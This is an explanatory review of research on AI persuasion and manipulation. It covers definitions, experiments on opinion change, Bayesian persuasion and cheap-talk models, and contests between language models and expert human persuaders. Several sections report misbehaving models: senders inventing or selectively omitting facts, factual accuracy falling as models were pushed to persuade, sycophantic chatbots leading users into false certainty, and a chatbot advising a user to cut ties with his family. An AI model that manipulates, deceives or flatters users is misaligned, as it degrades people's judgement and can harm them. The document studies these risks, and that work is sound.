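# How far AI persuasion can be measured and controlled when users respond as agents

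## What it means for an audience to respond as an agent

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do through communication. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text and can converse on almost any subject. Some people welcome the influence and sign up for coaching or weight-loss services because they want to be pushed. A general-purpose chatbot can also sway its users without being designed to. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gave three reasons for treating this as a new kind of risk. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply in real time, it can influence a person gradually over a long conversation, and no human reviews most of what it writes.

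A chatbot can adjust to a user only because the user replies, but users can do more than reply. Audience agency is the whole range of their responses: engaging or leaving, questioning, inferring the persuader's aim and discounting for it, steering the conversation, and checking claims elsewhere. Suppose a city is about to vote on a tax to pay for a tram line, and the campaign in favour puts a chatbot on its website. The campaign writes the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins and that users usually never see. An undecided resident who opens the page may ignore the chatbot, or ask one question and leave. If she stays, she can ask where the passenger forecast comes from. She may notice that every answer favours the tram, guess who is paying for the chatbot, and trust its other claims less. She can argue until it concedes that the tax will fall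 hardest on renters. Afterwards she can look up the forecast herself or ask a relative who drives a bus.

The usual experiment allows only some of these responses. Researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot and then measure whether their views have moved, as Simon (2026) describes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of this type, run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the topic with a model for at least five turns each way, and rated their belief again. They could question the model and disagree with it. Unlike the resident, they could not scroll past it, and they had a reason to keep typing. Simon argues that winning people's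 attention is the harder part of persuasion outside the laboratory, and an experiment that pays for attention cannot test that part.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is communication meant to change what a person believes or does, though scholars define its limits differently. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational research on persuasion, starts from the communication scholar O'Keefe's definition, which counts only attempts that succeed and leave the target free to choose. Requiring free choice separates persuasion from coercion, in which a threat leaves no acceptable alternative. Requiring success is less useful for testing AI models, because testers also want to count failed attempts.

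Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject. That particular person must be able to follow the reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues note that even a sound argument would be closer to disguised manipulation if it used technical terms the listener could not understand.

Manipulation is harder to define. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, list worry about deception among the main motives for resisting a message, but philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires deceit or concealment. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentionally and covertly steering someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. They argue that concealment matters because people can weigh an influence they know about. If the resident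 knows that the chatbot is trying to frighten her about traffic, she can ask herself how bad the traffic really is.

Much manipulation takes place in the open, which is a problem for defining it as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, all of which are hard to miss. Requiring only that the intention be hidden doesn't help, because a teenager who nags for a new phone plainly wants the phone. Susser and colleagues reply that such people are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it is a strained account of nagging.

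Two other families of theory cover some of the missing cases. The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that beliefs, emotions and attention each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short, for example by causing a false belief, disproportionate guilt or a focus on a side issue. A second family treats manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion. A patient who takes a drug to avoid annoying the doctor yields to this pressure without believing anything false about the drug.

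A workable definition of manipulation by AI has to cover both deception and pressure, so we can define it as persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning in ways such as these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that such either-or definitions don't explain what the two halves have in common, but this limitation is probably acceptable for someone who has to label chatbot transcripts. Philosophers usually also require that a manipulator intends to manipulate. El-Sayed and colleagues instead define manipulative *outputs* as text likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. A tester can apply that definition without first deciding whether a language model has intentions.

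Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. The tram chatbot deceives the resident if it falsely tells her that the tax will lapse after two years. It can manipulate her without saying anything false by dwelling on a real but very rare kind of road accident until she is too alarmed to think about cost. It is harder to classify a chatbot that offers ten true facts in favour of the tram and none against. It has given her reasons she can inspect, but the set as a whole may mislead her. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking in their list of manipulative devices. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since one speaker often does both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session.

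### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can wrong a person even when nothing bad comes of it. El-Sayed and colleagues call damage to someone's ability to reason and decide a *process harm*, and the bad belief, choice or event that follows an *outcome harm*. Only manipulation causes process harm, but rational persuasion can also lead to outcome harm. For example, someone may accept a good argument for giving a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. A resident whom the chatbot frightens into voting for the tram suffers a process harm even if she is happy with the tram for decades, because the chatbot got her vote by disabling her judgement.

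The researchers prioritize process over outcomes because people agree about process more readily. A chatbot that persuades users to count calories helps one person and endangers another who is already underweight, so a developer often cannot tell in advance whether the outcome will be good. The philosophical case for this priority has limits, because philosophers commonly treat manipulation as a wrong that can be justified when other considerations outweigh it.

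Akbulut and colleagues use the frequency of manipulative cues in the model's text (its propensity) as a proxy for process harm, and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour (its efficacy) as a proxy for outcome harm. The second proxy is loose, because a changed belief need not be a worse one, but they could hardly measure outcome harm directly, since no ethics board would let them cause participants real harm. They call this efficacy *persuasive* rather than manipulative because honest arguments and manipulative cues may both contribute to the change in belief. The size of a shift in opinion therefore does not show whether the person reasoned well.

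### How researchers estimate a persuasive effect

The persuasive effect is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people who encountered the persuader and comparable people who did not. Each resident has two possible scores, Y(1) for her support for the tram if she talks to the chatbot and Y(0) for her support if she does not. The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because she either has the conversation or she doesn't. Researchers instead estimate the average effect across many people by randomly assigning them to the chatbot or a control group, which makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. If residents chose for themselves, those already growing more supportive of the tram might be the ones who used the chatbot, and the estimate would include change that was happening without it.

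In an invented example, researchers recruit 200 residents, send 100 of them to the tram chatbot, and have the other 100 chat with a model about cooking. Everyone rates their support for the tram from 0 to 100 before and after chatting.

| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram chatbot | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Control | 50 | 53 | +3 |

The tram chatbot's estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 points, because support rose by eight points in the chatbot group and by three in the control group, which didn't use it. The control group's support may have risen because the local paper ran a favourable story that morning, or because answering the same question twice made people think about it. The campaign might advertise an eight-point gain, but a before-and-after change in one group also includes the effects of everything else that happened in between. If the news had been bad, support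 might have stayed at 50 in the chatbot group and fallen to 45 in the control group, and a study without a control group would have missed a real five-point effect.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 standard deviations. With 100 people in each group, an estimate based only on final scores has a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 1,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about two points. Asking the question beforehand usually narrows it further, because researchers can allow for where each person started.

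Simon describes one of the largest experiments so far, in which researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. Attitudes moved by around ten points out of 100 compared with a control group. That average could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved fifty and the rest didn't move at all.

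The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, control participants read information cards that the researchers had chosen to favour one side. The experiments therefore compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading. This shows what the conversation adds, but it may understate how far the chatbot would move someone who would otherwise have read nothing.

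People's choices to start or quit a conversation also affect estimates of how persuasive a chatbot is. Suppose the tram chatbot has a five-point effect on people who talk to it, but only two in every hundred visitors to the campaign's page do so. The average effect across all visitors is a tenth of a point. Those who talk to it may also be more curious than paid participants, or already half-convinced. If people quit during an experiment and the researchers analyse only those who finish, the groups may no longer be comparable, because the people who left could be the ones the chatbot annoyed.

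### How people resist persuasion that they recognise

Psychologists studied resistance to persuasion long before chatbots, and two of their accounts bear directly on what a user does after noticing an attempt to persuade. The first is *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, in which Friestad and Wright (1994) objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. Most studies of AI persuasion still treat the user as a passive recipient. The model describes how people learn about these goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. When someone recognises a tactic, the message means something different to them. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant listing that leaves out the hygiene grade. A reader who has thought about why a business might omit it sees a restaurant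 with something to hide, while other readers see an oversight.

People have to recognise a persuasion attempt before they can respond to it as one. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* makes this point about products placed in television programmes, where the attempt to sell is disguised and a notice may alert the viewer. Recognition does not always lead to distrust. In the four studies of *Beyond Skepticism*, drawing on persuasion knowledge could make consumers find a message more credible. The resident may work out that the campaign runs the chatbot and decide that a campaign which answers hard questions deserves a hearing. It is also uncertain how well knowledge of older media applies to chatbots, because most adults have had decades to learn how television advertisements work and only a few years of talking to language models.

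The other account is reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. People generally feel free to choose their own opinions, and when someone threatens that freedom, they become motivated to restore it. This motivation makes them less likely to comply, and if it is strong enough, they move away from the position the persuader wants. This can happen even when the advice is good or the person already agrees with it.

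Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, found that people can move away from their own opinion when someone else tries to impose it on them. They ran an experiment with 99 students at Duke University and analysed the results for 90. Each student expected to write short essays on five issues and received a note, supposedly from a partner, about which side to take on the first. The note always named the side the student already favoured. In the control group, the partner politely expressed a preference for that side, if the student did not mind. In the other two groups, the partner simply announced the decision. Some of these students expected the partner to decide for the first essay only, and the rest expected the partner to decide for all five. On a 31-point scale, the control group moved 1.37 points further towards their original view.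 Students who expected one imposed decision moved 0.27 points away from theirs, but the difference from the control group could easily be chance. Students who expected five imposed decisions moved 4.17 points away. This last group rated the partner about as likeable and competent as the control group did, so dislike is an unlikely explanation.

Reactance does not normally cause outright reversals like this. Sensenig and Brehm expected it to weaken an influence more often than reverse it, since a message may also carry good information or come from an expert, and people may care little about the issue. Later research points to modest effects. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a pooled analysis of 33 studies, found that language threatening people's freedom raised reactance, with a correlation of 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Persuasion tended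 to be lower when people felt more anger (a correlation of −0.23) or had more negative thoughts (−0.18). A chatbot that never gives orders and keeps asking for the user's opinion would presumably provoke little reactance, whatever goal its system prompt sets.

The review by Fransen and colleagues describes what people then do about an unwelcome message, and much of it matches the resident's options. People avoid the message, contest its content, source or tactics, or reinforce their existing view, sometimes by thinking of others who share it. The review does not include changing the persuader's position, which is understandable because the literature is largely about advertisements and other one-way messages. Some of the strategies rely on poor reasoning, so audience agency can lead people to resist good arguments as well as bad ones. For example, a smoker may accept that smoking causes cancer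 but decide that his own risk is low because the disease does not run in his family.

Fransen and colleagues also distinguish being motivated to resist persuasion from simply not changing one's mind. If an experiment finds no effect, participants may have recognized that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and resisted, or they may have found it dull. A developer who wants to know whether users can protect themselves has to find out which happened, for example by asking participants what they thought the chatbot's purpose was.

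### Three questions about control

Controllability is how reliably a developer, regulator or user can keep a model's persuasive outputs, or their effects, within chosen limits. It divides into three questions, and a good answer to one may help little with the others.

Measuring a chatbot's influence requires a control group, an outcome that matters (a vote or a payment as well as a rating on a scale), and participants with roughly the freedom that users have. A rule that forbids a chatbot to shift opinion "too far" can't be enforced if the only available figure comes from people whom researchers paid to stay in the conversation.

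El-Sayed and colleagues discuss ways for a developer to limit what a model writes, including instructions in the prompt, classifiers that flag manipulative text, and further training on human ratings. Testers can check much of this from transcripts. But a filter for manipulation will let rational persuasion through, as it should, and a campaign may be able to sway many voters with that alone.

Some ways of limiting a chatbot's effect on people leave its text unchanged. The operator might tell users what the chatbot is instructed to argue for, or a user might make a habit of checking one claim elsewhere before acting on it. These measures depend on how people choose to respond, so their results are hard to predict from the text. A notice about the chatbot's aim could lead a user to discount what it says, or could make the operator look honest and the chatbot more convincing. Its effect therefore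 has to be tested on people who are free to respond either way.

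## Models of persuasion with a reasoning listener

Economists have modelled the listener who should be hardest to fool, one who knows what the persuader wants and how he decides what to reveal, and who draws the correct conclusion from everything she hears. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that the persuader can often still benefit from talking to her without lying, because he controls which facts reach her.

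### The prosecutor and the judge

In a model of Bayesian persuasion, a sender and a listener are unsure whether a claim is true but agree on its probability, called the prior. The sender publicly commits to a rule that sets how likely each message is if the claim is true and if it is false. Chance then determines whether the claim is true, the rule produces a message, and the sender must pass it on unaltered. The listener uses Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to turn her prior into a new belief, called the posterior. She then does whatever is best for her given that belief.

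In their example, the sender is a prosecutor and the listener a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and is assumed to convict. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report whatever the investigation finds.

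Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that errs in one direction. It always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and it returns "guilty" for an innocent one with probability 3/7. For 100 defendants, this gives:

| | Report "guilty" | Report "innocent" | Total |
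|---|---|---|---|
| Actually guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Actually innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the judge sees "guilty", she uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of guilt as (1 × 0.3) ÷ (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

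The judge's reasoning does limit the prosecutor. Her beliefs after the report must average to her belief before it: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she expected the report to make her more convinced on average, she should already be more convinced. In general, if τ(μ) is the probability that the message leaves the listener with belief μ, and μ₀ is her prior, then Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀. Every conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, so the prosecutor can win at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60% of cases. If he had the investigation return "guilty" for half of the innocent, 65 of 100 defendants would get that report, but only 30 of them would be guilty. The probability of guilt given that report would fall to 0.46, and the judge would acquit them all.

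Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging constraint is the only one that Bayesian reasoning imposes. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100 (30 guilty people convicted and 40 innocent people acquitted), the same number as if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. A listener can do somewhat better when there is more than one fact at stake. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) consider an AI system that sees a string of yes-or-no facts and whose objective is to have a person guess "yes" as often as possible. They prove that, if the AI uses a rule that is best for this objective, the person can expect at most one and a half times as many correct guesses as from the prior alone.

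A study that recorded only average beliefs would find no persuasion in this example. The judge's average belief across cases is 0.3 before and after the prosecutor's reports, but convictions rise from none to 60%. The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts only when her belief reaches a threshold. When a report lowers her belief from 0.3 to 0, he loses nothing, since she would have acquitted anyway. The resident deciding whether to vote for the tram also has a threshold. If she were instead deciding how much to donate, and gave in proportion to her belief, a campaign that wanted only her money would gain nothing on average from such a rule.

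The judge could do better by moving first. If she commits to convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.75, and the prosecutor learns this before he designs the investigation, he can include only 10 false reports of guilt. She then convicts 40 people, and 90 of her 100 verdicts are right. *Information Bargaining* (2025) attributes the sender's advantage partly to private information and partly to making the first proposal. In its experiments, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, behaved much the same in repeated persuasion games as in repeated bargaining. A single user can hardly announce a standard of proof to a chatbot's operator, but a regulator or a large customer might.

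### When nothing binds the sender

Commitment is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as he would in any other communication game with the same listener. The prosecutor therefore can't convict more than 60% of defendants by becoming free to lie, as long as the judge knows he can.

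A campaign's chatbot normally offers no such commitment, because the operator can hide its system prompt and rewrite it overnight. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a better model for AI advisers is cheap talk, in which sending a message has no direct effect on either side's payoff and the listener cannot verify it. If the judge convicted whenever the prosecutor said "guilty", he would say it about everyone. The judge knows this, so she ignores him and acquits everyone. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes (Wolitzky, 2024), gives the general result that if the sender always wants the same one of two actions, no message can be informative in equilibrium, a state in which neither side would gain by behaving differently. No innocent person is convicted, but 30 guilty people go free because the judge has no reason to believe the prosecutor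 even when he is telling the truth.

A speaker can convey more if the two sides' interests partly agree, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a financial adviser knows what share of her savings a client should invest, from 0 to 1, and wants her to invest 0.12 more than that. If she believed his exact figures, he would overstate them by 0.12. She would learn to subtract 0.12, he would overstate them further, and she could no longer learn anything from them. But he can still credibly tell her something vaguer. If every share is equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the error, he can tell her at most whether the right share is below or above 0.26. She then invests the midpoint of that range, 0.13 or 0.63. If the right share is exactly 0.26, he would like her to invest 0.38, which is equally far from both. If it is lower he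 prefers 0.13, and if it is higher he prefers 0.63, so he has no reason to misreport. With a bias of 0.01 instead of 0.12, he can distinguish seven ranges, and with a bias of 0.25 or more he can convey nothing.

Language models reveal more in this game than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight of them the adviser's payoffs and collected 39,569 messages. The models usually stated the true number plus their own bias, instead of giving only a vague range. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried 82% of the information they could have carried, compared with the 18% the theory allows. The 82% figure excludes one model that often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number, but one who takes the message at face value will be wrong by exactly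 the bias. People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts. Models may not keep revealing this much, because some of the reasoning models did use the vaguer strategy once the researchers told them how many ranges to use.

Most real conversations mix claims that the listener can check with claims that she can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests this mix in a game between pairs of language models. The sender is given 12 or 24 details about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and the listener can pay to check a few of them. For one pair of models, the researchers also varied how much the listener could check. With no checking, the sender invented and exaggerated far more, and the listener's judgements were least accurate. When the listener could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender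 largely stopped inventing and left out unfavourable details instead. The listener's judgements were then most accurate, so checking helped even though the sender adapted to it.

### A test environment built on the theory

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned Bayesian persuasion into a test in which language models play both sender and listener. They drew claims from four collections of human arguments, including posts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One claim is that seatbelt laws are really about revenue from fines. The listener was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The researchers instructed it to act as a rational agent, update by Bayes' theorem and bear in mind that the sender was trying to influence it. The listener rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7 and asked a question. The sender, instructed to argue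 for the claim, replied, and the listener rated its support again. The static setting had one round of persuasion and the dynamic setting had three. The table gives the average rise in the listener's rating across 475 test cases.

| Sender | Static gain | Dynamic gain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
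| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

A single message had little effect on the listener, whoever wrote it. Over three rounds, the stronger models became much more persuasive than the weaker ones, which Cheng and You attributed to their adapting during the exchange. The test had no control group, so the differences between senders are more informative than the gains measured for each.

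The researchers then trained a smaller sender, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for improving the listener's rating. The sender's dynamic gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of the untrained 8B model, while its static gain stayed near zero (−0.01 before and 0.03 after). Some of the improvement carried over to listeners it had not trained against. With the better of two training methods, its dynamic gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.87 against Qwen2.5-7B.

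A reward of this kind gives equal credit to a sound argument and a manipulative one. When Cheng and You had a model classify the senders' tactics, appeals to evidence, credibility and impact were the most common, but a sender can appeal to evidence that doesn't exist. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) measures effectiveness as the shift in the listener's belief and separately judges the process against a list of 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which it classes as misaligned.

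The test departs from the theory in ways that probably make the listener easier to persuade. The sender never commits to a rule, and nothing forces it to be truthful. Yet the listener is told that the sender uses information "objectively", which few real users could count on. This makes the set-up closer to cheap talk with a trusting listener than to the prosecutor and the judge. In one sample exchange, the claim was that people stigmatise physical violence too much compared with other kinds of harm. The listener asked for statistics, DeepSeek-R1 supplied sentencing figures and a university study, and the listener moved from neutral to agreement. The listener could ask questions but could not look anything up. An ideal listener would have given those figures little weight, because a sender who always argues for the claim would have produced some figures whether or not the claim was right.

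The results also depend heavily on which model is the listener. DeepSeek-R1's static gain was 0.23 against Llama-3.1-8B, 0.71 against Qwen2.5-7B and 1.48 against Mistral-7B. Even the untrained 3B sender gained 1.21 against Mistral, about five times DeepSeek-R1's gain against Llama. To check that Llama was a reasonable stand-in, Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 transcripts. The reviewers judged that Llama's rating had moved in a sensible direction 77% of the time in the first round and 85% in the third. This makes Llama's behaviour plausible, but Cheng and You did not ask the reviewers whether the same arguments had changed their own minds.

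### From the ideal listener to a person

People differ from the judge in how they form beliefs as well as in what they know. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the model, meaning wording that shifts the listener's prior without giving her evidence, as an advertising slogan might. Suppose the prosecutor opens with alarming remarks about crime, and the judge's prior rises from 0.3 to 0.4 although the share of guilty defendants hasn't changed. He can now have the investigation return "guilty" for two-thirds of the innocent, because her belief in guilt after that result is still 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5. She applies Bayes' theorem correctly but convicts about 77 defendants in 100, 47 of them innocent, which is above the 60% ceiling that held without framing.

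Users also rarely know the sender's rule. One response is for the sender to describe it, as in He, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*. A car seller, for example, might tell a buyer to assume that he lies 80% of the time when a car is bad, and then work through what this implies. The buyer cannot check the 80%, so a dishonest seller can pick whatever number suits him. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both persuader and listener, the listener, which was familiar with the theory, accepted 80% of proposals backed by correct calculations and 56% of those backed by incorrect ones. It also accepted 75% when the calculations had no bearing on the decision, so much of the effect came from the message looking mathematical. In the same study, 25 AI researchers compared messages, and some found that explicit calculations made a message seem more authoritative even when they had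 not fully checked them.

A user who doesn't know how a chatbot chooses what to tell her has to infer it from the conversation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfect reasoner who talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds about a question with two possible answers. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot sees two pieces of evidence and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot favors neither answer itself, but picks or invents whatever evidence best supports the opinion she has just given. When the chatbot is always sycophantic and she assumes it is impartial, she becomes at least 99% sure of the wrong answer in about half of the simulations.

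Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this outcome rarer, as did making the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but even both measures together did not eliminate it. The aware user did worst against moderate sycophancy, because she could detect a chatbot that constantly agreed with her. She was also more vulnerable to selected true statements than to made-up ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

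Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal user as an upper bound on how well people could resist. This is a fair bound on reasoning, but the simulated user has no other source of information and never leaves the conversation. A real user can check other sources or leave, though she might not. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was living in a false universe, began to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept talking to it, and on its advice he cut ties with his family.

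## Contests between AI systems and expert human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with champion debaters and professional fundraisers in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Each participant talked to a single persuader, either a model or an expert, and the researchers compared how far each persuader shifted participants. The models were more persuasive than every group of experts. The experts matched them only after coaching, and only when the researchers had slowed the models down and restricted them to short messages.

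### The opponents and the size of the lead

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy statements from 0 to 100, before and after a typed conversation with a persuader who argued for it. One statement was that the UK should keep the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money and means having an unelected head of state. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject.

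Researchers first compared AI models with ordinary people recruited online, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The debaters also held about five practice conversations each, without learning how persuasive they had been. The models were more persuasive than all three groups. The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Unrestricted models were still more persuasive than the coached debaters.

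Debaters train to impress judges, so Hackenburg and colleagues next tested professional persuaders. They recruited 19 canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations each. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead. They moved participants 6.9 points more than the control conversation did. The models moved participants 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), so the models' effect was almost twice the canvassers'.

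The last experiment measured donations. AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, supplied 18 canvassers. They competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. (An earlier version of the paper reported increases of 6.4 and 17.2 pence, a ratio of nearly three.) People may give more freely from a bonus they have just received than from their own savings, so the ratio might not hold for larger sums.

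The researchers had instructed Claude to use one strategy, explaining what a small donation achieves, but participants also rated it above the canvassers on six other techniques, including getting them to plan how they would act and leading them from a small commitment to a larger one. Claude may have used techniques that its instructions did not mention, in which case naming a strategy in the system prompt is a weak way to limit a model. Alternatively, participants who enjoyed the conversation may have rated Claude highly on everything.

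The experiments held the human experts back by not letting them paste in text, a rule that kept out AI-generated messages, or type while waiting for a reply. Campaign workers who text voters can paste in prepared facts. Canvassers are also more used to talking than typing, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive in speech or face to face, or when the listener already knows and trusts them.

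The result also depends on who judges. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. It won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth of 21 contestants. The judges were onlookers who scored the quality of the debate, and a speaker can win on quality without changing anyone's mind. Llama is also older than most of the models in the 2026 experiments.

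### Where the advantage comes from

Two large projects published in December 2025 had already suggested an explanation. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The 2,306 American participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

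Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report an average shift of two to three points out of 100 in the United States, with the largest shifts among people who opposed a candidate. They note that political advertising typically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports a shift of almost four points towards Harris among Trump supporters, and of up to ten points among opposing voters in Canada and Poland. About one respondent in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in the other two countries, switched the candidate they intended to vote for. Chatbots that argued about policy were more persuasive than those that argued about personality, and chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive.

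The other project tested what makes a model persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the British experiments that Simon describes, which covered 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, its instructions, the information it had about the user, and its post-training, which is the further training that follows initial training on a large body of text. The table shows how much each change added to a persuasive effect that was usually between seven and ten points.

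| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, differing only in post-training | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (leading commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

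Personalisation, which many people fear most, added the least to persuasiveness. For the reply-picking method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's view. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Rules that apply only to the largest companies' chatbots would not cover a campaign that did this with a free model.

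Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them use more facts. The levers study measures this as information density, the number of checkable claims per conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than ten under other instructions. Some techniques that work for human campaigners did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

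As the number of factual claims rose, so did the number of false ones. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, the share of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. They also estimated that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

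The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made somewhat more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not increase persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Instructing a model to be accurate might therefore leave most of its influence intact.

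The 2026 contests fit the same pattern. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect (R² of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, humans and models differed by about one point, which could have been chance.

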